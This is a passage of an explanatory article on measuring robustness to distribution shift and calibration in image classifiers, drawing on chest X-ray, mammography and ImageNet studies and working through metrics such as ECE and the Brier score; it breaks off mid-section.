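# Robustness to distribution shift and calibration: measuring two requirements and how they interact

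## What the two requirements ask of a model

A machine-learning classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or an X-ray, and returns an answer along with a probability that the answer is right. People who rely on such a model usually want it to stay accurate when its inputs no longer resemble its training data, which is called robustness to distribution shift. They also want its probabilities to match how often its answers are right, which is called calibration. A model can have one property without the other, so each needs its own test.

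### Distribution shift in three hospitals

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers train or tune a model on and the data that the model meets in use. For example, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University hospital network. A neural network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its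 figure is rough (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885), but even the top of that interval is below 0.931.

Part of the 0.931 AUC had little to do with signs of pneumonia in the lungs. Pneumonia was so much more common in the Mount Sinai data that ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The team trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. A model that can recognise the hospital can use that to predict pneumonia, but this doesn't help it with X-rays from Indiana.

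The hospitals differed in at least three ways, and researchers have a name for each.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x), that leaves the relation between input and correct answer, P(y|x), unchanged. Here x is the X-ray and y is the diagnosis. Mount Sinai's patients were 63 years old on average, against 47 at NIH and 50 in Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. For MRI scans, *Machine Learning Techniques for MRI Data Processing at Expanding Scale* (2024) lists field strength, coil placement and device manufacturer among the usual causes of covariate shift.

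Not everyone would class a new scanner as covariate shift. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) keep a separate category, acquisition shift, for changes in how a machine records an unchanged body. The distinction is useful because if a new scanner renders healthy tissue the way the old one rendered a tumour, the same pixels now point to a different diagnosis, and P(y|x) has not stayed fixed. Much of the machine-learning literature uses the term more loosely. For example, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, count artificially corrupted photographs as covariate shift.

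Label shift is a change in how common each class is, P(y), while the way each class typically looks, P(x|y), stays the same. The X-ray data include an extreme case. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a certain shadow shows up on 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of X-rays without. At Mount Sinai's rate, Bayes' rule gives the probability of pneumonia given the shadow as 0.8 × 0.342 / (0.8 × 0.342 + 0.1 × 0.658), or about 81%. At NIH's rate, that probability is about 9%.

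Concept shift is a change in which answer counts as correct for a given input, so P(y|x) changes. Mount Sinai's labels came from software that read the radiologists' reports and marked an X-ray as positive even when the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The other two hospitals' labels were stricter, so the same X-ray could be labelled as pneumonia in one data set and not in another. Castro and colleagues give the example of an international project whose centres use different grading scales, or where trainees annotate at one site and senior radiologists at another. *Machine Learning Techniques for MRI Data Processing at Expanding Scale* points out that even one person's annotations drift over the years.

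Distinguishing the kinds of shift matters because some are easier to correct than others. According to Castro and colleagues, a model that has learned the right relation stays valid when only the patient population changes, provided its training data covered that kind of patient. When only prevalence changes and the new rate is known, a statistical correction exists. When the definitions change, they see no clear solution short of relabelling data. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) likewise ranks concept shift as the most severe kind. In real hospitals, though, these shifts rarely occur separately, and Zech and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate the causes in their data.

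The discussion so far concerns shifted data, meaning inputs from a changed source that still have a correct answer within the task. Unrelated data are a different problem because they have no correct answer within the task. For example, Ovadia and colleagues took networks that sort pictures into ten kinds of animal and vehicle and tested them on photographs of house numbers. Nobody can compute accuracy or calibration in that case, so one can only check whether confidence drops. Papers often use "out-of-distribution" for both situations, so it helps to check which one a given result concerns.

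### Robustness, confidence, calibration

Robustness to distribution shift is how well a model's accuracy holds up on shifted data. Security researchers also use the word for resistance to an adversary's attacks, which is a separate subject. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained standard models to spot tumours on tissue slides from several hospitals as part of *WILDS*, a collection of data sets with real-world shifts. Average accuracy was 93.2% on other slides from the same hospitals and 70.3% on slides from a new one. Harder slides at the new hospital could in principle explain some of the gap, but a 23-point drop is still a clear failure of robustness for anyone who planned to use the model there.

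A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer being right. If the pneumonia model puts the probability of pneumonia at 10% and the cut-off is 50%, its answer is "no pneumonia" and its confidence in that answer is 90%.

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right. A single answer can't show whether a model is calibrated, so calibration always describes a model on a particular set of data. Zech and colleagues compared the predicted probability of pneumonia with its observed frequency when they tested networks trained at one hospital on patients from another. A slope of 1 would mean that the two rise at the same rate. The slope was 0.047 for a Mount Sinai network tested on NIH patients and 10.4 for an NIH network tested on Mount Sinai patients. The first network predicted far too much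 pneumonia and the second far too little, as would be expected from the difference in prevalence between the hospitals.

To turn any of these properties into a requirement, someone has to set a threshold and name the data. "The model should be robust" is too vague to test, but "accuracy of at least 75% on chest X-rays from this hospital's current scanners" can be tested. If the data isn't named, the result is ambiguous. For example, the tumour models of Koh and colleagues reach 75% on average at the familiar hospitals but fall short of it at the new one.

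The threshold depends on the model's job. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, contrast two uses of a breast-screening model. A model that moves urgent cases to the front of the queue has to catch nearly every cancer, and many false alarms may be acceptable. A model that serves as the second reader of each mammogram should make about as many errors of each type as a human reader does. For either job, developers set the threshold on validation data and assume that future patients and machines will resemble those data. Pathologists already recognize that this assumption can stop holding. According to *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology*, switching to a new model of slide scanner generally counts as a major change and calls for comprehensive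 re-validation, whereas replacing a scanner with one of the same model may need only a limited equivalence check.

### Four models on the same shifted data

Suppose a hospital tests four models on X-rays from a new scanner. It requires accuracy of at least 75% and a calibration error of at most 5 percentage points on these X-rays. Calibration error is normally the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Real models' confidence varies between answers, but assume for simplicity that each model gives every answer the same confidence. Each model then has only one group, so its calibration error is the gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

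| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration error | Accuracy at least 75%? | Calibration error at most 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 95% | 15 points | yes | no |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0 points | no | yes |
| C | 80% | 80% | 0 points | yes | yes |
| D | 60% | 95% | 35 points | no | no |

Out of 1,000 X-rays, model A gets 800 right, but its confidence implies 950. Model B gets 600 right, which matches its confidence. Model C is as accurate as A, and model D is as confident as A but makes twice as many mistakes, so telling A apart from both C and D requires measuring both accuracy and confidence.

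The failures also need different fixes. Lowering A's confidence to 80% turns it into C without changing any answers. Adjusting B's confidence would not fix B, which needs 150 more correct answers out of 1,000 to meet the accuracy requirement. That requires a better model or better data.

Models with about the same accuracy can also differ widely in calibration in practice. In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) adapted an image-text model to grade diabetic eye disease, using six methods that each adjust only a small set of parameters. Averaged over four sets of retina photographs, one method had about 72% accuracy and a calibration error of about 11.5 points. Three others had comparable accuracy but calibration errors between 3.5 and 4.8 points.

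Model B has another weakness that neither of the hospital's requirements measures. Its 60% confidence is correct for the batch as a whole, but it is the same for the 600 right answers and the 400 wrong ones, so a radiologist with time to recheck 400 X-rays cannot tell which 400 to choose. Model C has the same weakness, with 200 mistakes to find. Both models lack discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its general level. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) treats discrimination and calibration as two parts of predictability and notes that average accuracy does not capture such properties.

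Another model could give 70% confidence to half of the X-rays and 50% to the other half, and be right at exactly those rates. Like B, it would have 60% accuracy and zero calibration error, but 250 of its 400 mistakes would be in the lower-confidence half, so the radiologist would know to start there. Ovadia and colleagues describe the general version of B's problem. A model that ignores its input and always returns the base rate of each class is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions contain no information about the individual case.

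The reverse can also happen. A model that is also 60% accurate might give 99% confidence to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one. Any cut-off between 90% and 99% then separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, yet the model's calibration error is almost 37 percentage points.

The breast-screening study has a milder case of this from real scanners. (In medical papers, "discrimination" usually means separating sick patients from healthy ones, which is slightly different from separating right answers from wrong ones, but the same logic holds.) Roschewitz and colleagues, some of them at Kheiron Medical Technologies, set the cut-off of a cancer-detection model on mammograms from one manufacturer's scanner and then ran the model on three others. The AUC stayed about the same on all three, so the model still ranked cancers above healthy breasts about as well as before. On one scanner,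 however, the scores had shifted so far that the old cut-off was in the wrong place, and Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.295. It rose to 0.651 after the team realigned the scores with those from the original scanner, without using any diagnoses. The correction is the team's own method, and on the other two scanners it left the index almost unchanged, though it restored the intended balance between missed cancers and false alarms.

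The two requirements also overlap a little in this case. A shift in the level of the scores is only a calibration problem if people just read the scores, but when a fixed cut-off turns the scores into answers, the same shift can also make those answers less accurate.

### Where the two concerns come from

Calibration is the older concern and began with the assessment of forecasters. Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that verifying weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, partly because nobody could agree on a scale of goodness. The Brier score, named after him, is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gave the definition that is still usual, in which, for example, 30 percent of the events to which a well-calibrated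 forecaster assigns a 30 percent probability occur in the long run. Decision analysts applied this requirement to human experts well before it was applied to neural networks.

Image classifiers can lose accuracy even on new data collected to match their original test sets. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), researchers built new test sets for two standard collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet, but the models' ranking barely changed. The researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder pictures rather than to years of tuning against the old test sets. If accuracy falls that much after a careful attempt to reproduce the same data, it could well fall further when a model is used in a new hospital. The ten data sets that Koh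 and colleagues assembled the following year all show substantial drops, but the team chose them for that reason and also found real-world shifts that reduced accuracy little.

In a large 2019 comparison, Ovadia and colleagues measured both accuracy and calibration on the same increasingly distorted inputs. On photographs, both got worse as the distortion grew. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also gives robustness and calibration separate scores for agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps.

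## How each requirement is measured on shifted data

To measure either requirement, testers run the same model on two datasets with known answers, one in-distribution and one shifted. They have no single agreed formula for scoring the results, and for robustness in particular, the choice of formula can change which of two models looks better.

### Accuracy before and after the shift

A model has accuracy acc₁ on in-distribution data and acc₂ on shifted data. Testers can report acc₂ by itself, the drop acc₁ − acc₂, or the ratio acc₂ / acc₁, which is the share of its accuracy that the model keeps. These measures can rank models differently. If model E falls from 90% to 72% and model F falls from 70% to 63%, E has the higher acc₂, but F has the smaller drop (7 points against 18) and the higher ratio (0.9 against 0.8).

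| Measure | Model E | Model F | Which looks better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on shifted data | 72% | 63% | E |
| Drop | 18 points | 7 points | F |
| Share of accuracy kept | 80% | 90% | F |
| Effective robustness (explained below) | −7.7 points | +5.5 points | F |

Out of 1,000 shifted cases, E gets 720 right and F gets 630, so E is the better choice for those cases. The drop and the ratio show how misleading in-distribution accuracy would be on its own. They make poor targets, though, because a model that guesses at random loses no accuracy under most shifts.

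Effective robustness comes from Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They wanted to separate robustness from general accuracy, since a model that is better on ordinary data is usually better on shifted data too. In their own example, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. They would call the 80% model more robust even though it ends up a point lower. Their measure compares a model with what one would expect from its in-distribution accuracy:

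effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here β(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same acc₁ reach. It comes from a line fitted to the results of 78 standard ImageNet models that had no special robustness training, after each accuracy a was transformed to log(a / (1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On ImageNetV2, a 2019 remake of the ImageNet test set, the line fits almost perfectly, with an r² that rounds to 1.00.

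The table above uses a simpler straight line for the same test set from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*: acc₂ = 1.11 × acc₁ − 20.2 percentage points. The line predicts 79.7% for E and 57.5% for F, so E is below expectation and F is above it. The line would be different for another test set. If models as accurate as E typically reached 70% on that set and models as accurate as F typically reached 65%, E would have positive effective robustness and F would not. An effective robustness figure therefore means little without naming the test set and the models used to fit the line.

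A training method can also raise effective robustness while making a model less accurate everywhere. To catch this, Taori and colleagues add relative robustness, which is acc₂ with the method minus acc₂ without it. They consider a method useful only if both effective and relative robustness are positive.

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) tested image models on paintings, cartoons and other renditions of familiar objects. The error rate of ResNet-50, a widely used network, rose from 7.9% on photographs to 63.9% on renditions, a gap of 56 points. Adversarial training, which uses deliberately perturbed images, cut the gap to 43.5 points, the smallest in their comparison, but mainly by raising the error on photographs to 25.1%. The error on renditions also rose, to 68.6%, so relative robustness was −4.7 points. Combining two methods that distort the training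 images in varied ways gave a slightly larger gap, 45.2 points, but an error on renditions of only 53.2%.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, had met the same problem with ImageNet-C, their test set of artificially damaged photographs. Some kinds of damage are much harder to cope with than others, so they divide a model's error rate by that of AlexNet, the first convolutional network to win the ImageNet competition. With E for error rate, c for the type of damage and s for its severity from 1 to 5:

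corruption error = Σₛ E(model, c, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, c, s)

The average over all types of damage is called the mean corruption error, or mCE. The relative mCE replaces each error rate with its increase over the error rate on undamaged photographs. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%, so it made roughly a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet on damaged photographs. Its relative mCE was 105%, which means that damage raised its error rate slightly more than it raised AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the newer networks did better on damaged photographs mostly because they were better at classifying photographs in general.

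### What the shifted test sets contain

ImageNet's standard test consists of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, and researchers have built several shifted versions of it.

ImageNet-C applies 15 types of damage, including sensor noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, to the standard test photographs. Each type has five severities, which makes 75 altered copies of the data. This is covariate shift in the loose sense. The advantage of ImageNet-C is that testers control the size of the shift and can measure how accuracy and calibration change as severity rises. Its weakness is that developers could train a model on the same 15 types. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage this and supply four extra types for tuning. According to *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023), later sets include ImageNet-C-bar, with damage that looks different from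 the original 15 types, and ImageNet-3DCC, which uses the three-dimensional geometry of a scene to make effects such as fog more realistic.

The team behind ImageNetV2 collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, as ImageNet's makers had. They kept to pictures uploaded in a similar period and gave crowd workers the original labelling instructions. It is unclear what kind of shift this is, or whether it is much of a shift. The team could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate pictures. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues cite a reanalysis that corrects for statistical bias in how the pictures were selected and puts the accuracy drop at 3.6%, instead of 11% to 14%. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) counts ImageNetV2 as in-distribution data. A good result on ImageNetV2 is therefore weak evidence about how a model would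 perform at a new hospital.

ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, in forms such as embroidery, origami, tattoos and toys. ImageNet's annotators had instructions to accept only photographs, so this is a large covariate shift. The renditions mostly keep an object's shape but not its texture.

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A, described in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, from unedited photographs in 200 classes, keeping only those that ResNet-50 got wrong. For dragonflies, for example, they started with 81,413 pictures. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, a further filter for variety left 1,452, and people picked 80 of those by hand. The full set has 7,500 photographs, and the team estimates that human accuracy on it is about 90%. ImageNet-A doesn't fit neatly under covariate, label or concept shift, because it is defined by one network's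 mistakes. ResNet-50's accuracy on it is close to zero by design, so its calibration error is close to its average confidence, however well calibrated it is on other photographs. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 were also near chance, while for stronger models each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Comparisons between models weaker and stronger than ResNet-50 therefore partly reflect how the set was made.

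(The same paper introduced ImageNet-O, a test set of unrelated data with 2,000 pictures.)

When a shifted set covers only some classes, acc₁ has to be measured on those classes. ResNet-50's accuracy is about 76% over all 1,000 ImageNet classes but 92% over the 200 in ImageNet-R. Its drop on the renditions is 56 points from 92%, but would appear to be only 40 points from the more familiar 76%.

In WILDS, the collection of real-world shifts by Koh and colleagues, each example belongs to a domain, such as a hospital, a camera or a country. The training data are a mixture of domains and the test data are a different mixture:

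P_train = Σ_d q_d(train) × P_d and P_test = Σ_d q_d(test) × P_d

P_d is the distribution of data in domain d, and q_d is that domain's share of the data. In some of the data sets, training and test data share no domains, which researchers call domain generalization. One is Camelyon17, the set of tumour slides, which has 455,954 image patches from five hospitals. *Causally Guided Gaussian Perturbations for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Medical Imaging* (2025) lists patient demographics, tissue preparation, scanners and staining as differences between the hospitals. Another is iWildCam, in which a model must recognise animals photographed by 323 camera traps. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) lists camera angle, lighting, background and vegetation as the things that vary in iWildCam. It uses both data sets to test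 calibration.

In other WILDS data sets, every test domain also occurs in training, but in different proportions. Koh and colleagues call this subpopulation shift and usually score a model by its worst domain. For example, one of their models classified land use in satellite images with 55.3% accuracy for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa. If 90% of the test images came from the Americas and the rest from Africa, average accuracy would be about 53%, which would barely reflect the model's poor results on Africa. For completely new domains, the usual score is the average.

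Researchers disagree about how well robustness to artificial corruptions predicts robustness to natural shifts. Taori and colleagues compared models' effective robustness to image corruptions with their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and found a correlation of only 0.24. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues responded by testing models on 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that the results tracked those for artificial blur. These findings are compatible. Artificial blur is a reasonable stand-in for real blur, but there is no particular reason to expect it to predict the effect of a new country or a different way of collecting photographs.

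### From a definition of calibration to a number

For a task with several classes, a model f turns an input X into a list of probabilities, one for each class. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual formal condition. A model is calibrated if, for every possible list p and every class y,

P(Y = y | f(X) = p) = p_y

In words, among all inputs for which the model returns the list p, class y is the correct one a fraction p_y of the time. Most studies test a weaker condition, top-label calibration, which concerns only the class that the model actually chooses:

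P(Y = argmax f(X) | max f(X) = p\*) = p\*

The difference matters to anyone who uses the probabilities below the top one. Suppose a model gives many X-rays the same probabilities: 60% for pneumonia, 30% for a collapsed lung and 10% for a healthy chest. If 60% of these X-rays actually show pneumonia, 10% a collapsed lung and 30% a healthy chest, the model passes the top-label condition but fails the full one, and a doctor who uses only the first diagnosis would not notice the error.

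On shifted data the condition is the same, but the probability P now refers to the shifted cases. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from top-label calibration. In theory, one would compare confidence with accuracy at every exact level of confidence. In practice, hardly any two answers have exactly the same confidence, so testers sort the n answers into m bins B₁ to B_m by confidence and compare averages:

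ECE = Σᵢ (|Bᵢ| / n) × |accuracy(Bᵢ) − confidence(Bᵢ)|

Here |Bᵢ| is the number of answers in bin i. The table shows the calculation for 1,000 answers in three bins.

| Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Difference | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.050 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010 |

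The ECE is 0.105, or 10.5 percentage points. The model got 425 + 180 + 90 = 695 answers right, so its accuracy is 0.695.

Mean confidence is 0.80, so the confidence gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) is also 0.105. It equals the ECE here because the model is overconfident in every bin. If the 200 least confident answers had an accuracy of 0.55 instead of 0.45, the model would be underconfident on them by as much as it is now overconfident. ECE would still be 0.105, but overall accuracy would be 0.715 and the confidence gap would shrink to 0.085. ECE has no sign, so the confidence gap should be reported beside it to show the direction of the error.

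Testers often use AUROC to measure discrimination, which neither number captures. It is the same statistic as the AUC in the pneumonia study, but here it measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. In the table's example it is about 0.70, with ties counting half.

### How the number of bins can reverse a result

The ECE formula only estimates the true calibration error, and Minderer and colleagues describe two biases that push the estimate in opposite directions.

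Putting answers with different confidence into one bin can hide calibration error, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out. In the modified example, with an accuracy of 0.55 in the least confident group, the ECE is 0.105 with three bins but 0.085 with a single bin for all 1,000 answers. Pooling data from several hospitals has the same effect if a model is overconfident at one and underconfident at another.

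More bins reduce this problem but leave fewer answers in each, so chance differences can look like calibration error. A perfectly calibrated model is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, but in a bin of 25 such answers, its observed accuracy will differ from 80% by about 6 percentage points on average. With 1,000 answers per bin, the average difference is about 1 point. ECE uses absolute values, so chance differences in either direction increase it.

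This second bias depends on how accurate the model is. Minderer and colleagues derive it for a version of ECE with squared differences, which is easier to handle. Let C be the confidence of an answer, and let A be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a bin with nᵢ answers,

E[(mean C − mean A)²] = (E[C] − E[A])² + (1/nᵢ) × (Var[A] + Var[C] − 2 Cov[C, A])

The first term on the right is the true squared difference, and the rest is bias. Var[A] equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.0475 at 95%. With 100 answers per bin, a perfectly calibrated model that is always 50% confident would have a measured ECE of about 4 points, and one that is always 95% confident would have about 1.7 points. More accurate models also tend to have a higher covariance between confidence and being right, which reduces their bias further.

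The effect is large enough that the same predictions can support opposite conclusions about whether more accurate models are better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues recalibrated a family of image models that differed in size and amount of training, then plotted ECE against error rate. The points fell close to a straight line, but whether the line rose or fell depended on the number of bins. The more accurate models had higher ECE with few bins but lower ECE with many, because the bias then added so much to the ECE of the less accurate models.

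Comparisons between in-distribution and shifted data are especially prone to this because accuracy is lower on the shifted data and the shifted test set is often smaller. Minderer and colleagues use 100 bins with equal numbers of answers, so each bin holds 400 answers for their 40,000 ImageNet photographs and 100 for ImageNetV2. Where a perfectly calibrated model is right 70% of the time, chance alone would produce an average difference between confidence and accuracy of about 1.8 points in a bin of 400 and 3.7 points in a bin of 100. Real differences between models are often smaller than that. For example, Minderer and colleagues compare two sizes of one model, with ECEs of 1.0 and 1.7 points.

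Testers can remove part of the problem by drawing the same number of cases from both data sets, and they can check the rest by repeating the calculation with different numbers of bins. Minderer and colleagues also recommend looking at accuracy and calibration together. The ranking of models by ECE alone changed with how they calculated ECE, but the set of Pareto-optimal models rarely did. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other model is better on one measure and at least as good on the other.

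### What the Brier score includes besides calibration

The Brier score needs no bins. If cᵢ is the confidence of answer i and aᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

Brier score = (1/n) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − aᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. Brier's original version adds up the squared differences for all classes, so it runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. A forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. ECE lacks this property, since a model that always returns the base rate can have an ECE of zero.

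If one groups answers that have the same confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σₖ (nₖ/n) × (cₖ − accₖ)²
- resolution = Σₖ (nₖ/n) × (accₖ − acc)²
- uncertainty = acc × (1 − acc)

Here nₖ, cₖ and accₖ are the size, confidence and accuracy of group k, and acc is overall accuracy. Reliability measures calibration, and lower values are better despite the name. Resolution is high when accuracy differs a lot between groups, which means confidence separates the cases the model gets right from those it gets wrong. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. If all answers within each group have the same confidence, the score for the 1,000-answer example is 0.01225 − 0.02673 + 0.21198 = 0.1975, and calibration accounts for very little of it.

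The score can therefore improve while calibration stays the same. For model B from the previous section, with 60% confidence and 60% accuracy throughout, reliability and resolution are both zero, so the Brier score is 0.24. The variant with 70% confidence for half of the X-rays and 50% for the other half scores 0.23. If the two confidences are 90% and 30% instead, which requires at least four classes, the score is 0.15. All three models have the same accuracy and are perfectly calibrated, so the whole improvement comes from better discrimination.

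The Brier score can improve even while calibration gets worse. Suppose half of a model's answers have 90% confidence and 85% accuracy, and the other half have 45% confidence and 35% accuracy. Its overall accuracy is 60%, the same as model B's. Its ECE is worse, at 7.5 points compared with zero for model B, but its Brier score is better, at 0.184 compared with 0.24. A lower Brier score is therefore not enough to show that a method improves calibration.

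The Brier score is also harder to interpret under distribution shift, because its uncertainty term changes with accuracy. If accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, this term rises from 0.09 to 0.21, so the score can get much worse even if the model remains perfectly calibrated. It is safer to compare different models on the same data or to report the three parts of the score separately, although separating them for real models requires groups, which brings back the problem of bins. Minderer and colleagues use another method, similar to effective robustness, in which they fit a line that predicts each model's Brier score from its error rate and then measure how far the model is above or below the line.

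### When people disagree about the right answer

All of these formulas assume that each case has one correct answer. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, examined what happens when people disagree. Suppose 55 out of 100 people think that one sentence follows from another and 45 think that it might or might not. A majority vote labels this pair "follows". A model that gives "follows" a probability of 95% gets an excellent Brier score of 0.005 (0.05² + 0.05², summed over both answers), while a model that gives it 55%, the share of people who chose it, gets 0.405.

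The order reverses if one compares the models with the spread of human judgments:

Brier score against human judgments = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σₖ (fₖ(xᵢ) − qᵢₖ)²

Here fₖ(xᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to class k for case i, and qᵢₖ is the share of people who chose that class. The model at 95% now scores 0.32, and the model at 55% scores a perfect 0.

Dogah used two data sets that record such disagreement. CIFAR-10H has an average of 51 human judgments for each of 10,000 small photographs, and ChaosNLI has 100 for each of its ambiguous sentence pairs. Dogah recalibrated three sizes of image model and three sizes of language model by temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw output scores by one fitted number, the temperature. For each model, Dogah fitted one temperature to single labels and another to half of the human judgments, then compared the two on the other half.

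The temperature fitted to single labels did worse against the human judgments in all nine combinations of model and data. The difference in Brier score was small for photographs (0.002 to 0.003) and much larger for sentence pairs (0.045 to 0.134). The temperature fitted to human judgments was always higher, by a factor of 1.26 to 3.48, which makes a model less confident. A second recalibration method gave the same pattern.

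In one case, choosing a temperature only by the usual measure, ECE against the majority labels, would have meant rejecting the one that better matched human judgments. For the smallest language model on one half of ChaosNLI, switching to the temperature fitted to human judgments improved the Brier score against those judgments from 0.184 to 0.140 but worsened ECE from 0.091 to 0.130.

However, single labels may not explain the whole difference. In the other five language-model cases, the temperature fitted to human judgments also reduced ECE against the majority labels. That would be surprising if only the type of label mattered, since a temperature fitted to single labels should do well on single labels. A likely explanation is that the temperature for human judgments was fitted on ambiguous sentence pairs like those in the test, while the other was fitted on a separate validation set. Part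 of the measured difference would then come from ordinary distribution shift. The study is also a preprint by a single author, and its largest model has about 340 million parameters, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in current frontier models.

Human disagreement is probably a bigger problem on shifted data than on in-distribution data. A heavily blurred photograph in ImageNet-C keeps the label of the sharp original, even if people who saw only the blurred version would disagree about what it shows. If a model gives such pictures 50% confidence and is right about 80% of them, its ECE on them is 30 percentage points, although 50% might fairly reflect what people could tell from the pictures.

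## Why calibration on one distribution does not carry over to another

How often a model is right depends on the cases it is given, so the same model can be calibrated at one hospital and overconfident at another, even if the disease looks the same at both.

### One score for two kinds of X-ray

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a hospital's X-rays come from a fixed scanner and half from portable machines. Model G assigns 70% confidence to every answer. It is right for 90% of the fixed-scanner X-rays and 50% of the portable ones, which averages to 70%, so G is perfectly calibrated. Then the hospital admits more patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department, and portable X-rays rise to 80% of the total. G's accuracy is now 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58, so it is overconfident by 12 points. If fixed-scanner X-rays had risen to 80% instead, its accuracy would be 82% and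 it would be underconfident by 12 points.

Model H gives the same answers as G, but with 90% confidence for fixed-scanner X-rays and 50% for portable ones.

| | Fixed scanner | Portable | Average when 50% are portable | Average when 80% are portable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of both models | 90% | 50% | 70% | 58% |
| Confidence of G | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Confidence of H | 90% | 50% | 70% | 58% |

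H stays calibrated for any mix of the two kinds of X-ray, but its accuracy still falls from 70% to 58%, as G's does. H's advantage is that its mean confidence also falls, so the hospital could notice the problem before checking any diagnoses.

This is a covariate shift because the mix of X-rays has changed but the relation between an X-ray and its diagnosis has not. The relation between G's score and how often G is right has changed, though, because G gives easy and hard X-rays the same score. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, proves that a score keeps its relation to the label under every covariate shift within the range of the old data if and only if the score is sufficient, meaning that knowing the whole input would not improve on the probability given by the score alone. G's score isn't sufficient, because knowing which machine took the X-ray changes the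 probability from 70% to either 90% or 50%. An insufficient score can still keep its relation to the label under particular shifts. For example, G would stay calibrated if the hospital took twice as many X-rays of both kinds.

Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, show the same failure in a small neural network. They generated points in a plane, with a known probability of a positive label at each location, then changed where the points fell without changing those probabilities. They recalibrated the network on the old points, so that 70% to 80% of the points with scores between 0.7 and 0.8 were positive, but nearly 100% of the new points with those scores were positive. Recalibration had made the network's calibration on the new points worse.

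More recent image models have the same problem. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a digit-recognition model was trained and recalibrated on two image collections. Its ECE was 1.5 points on those collections and 16.2 points on a third.

### Exact probabilities protect calibration but not accuracy

H stays calibrated because it gives the exact probability for each kind of X-ray, and this works for any covariate shift within the range of the training data. Let f(x) be a model's predicted probability of pneumonia for X-ray x. The model's error on that X-ray is

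e(x) = |f(x) − P(y = 1 | x)|

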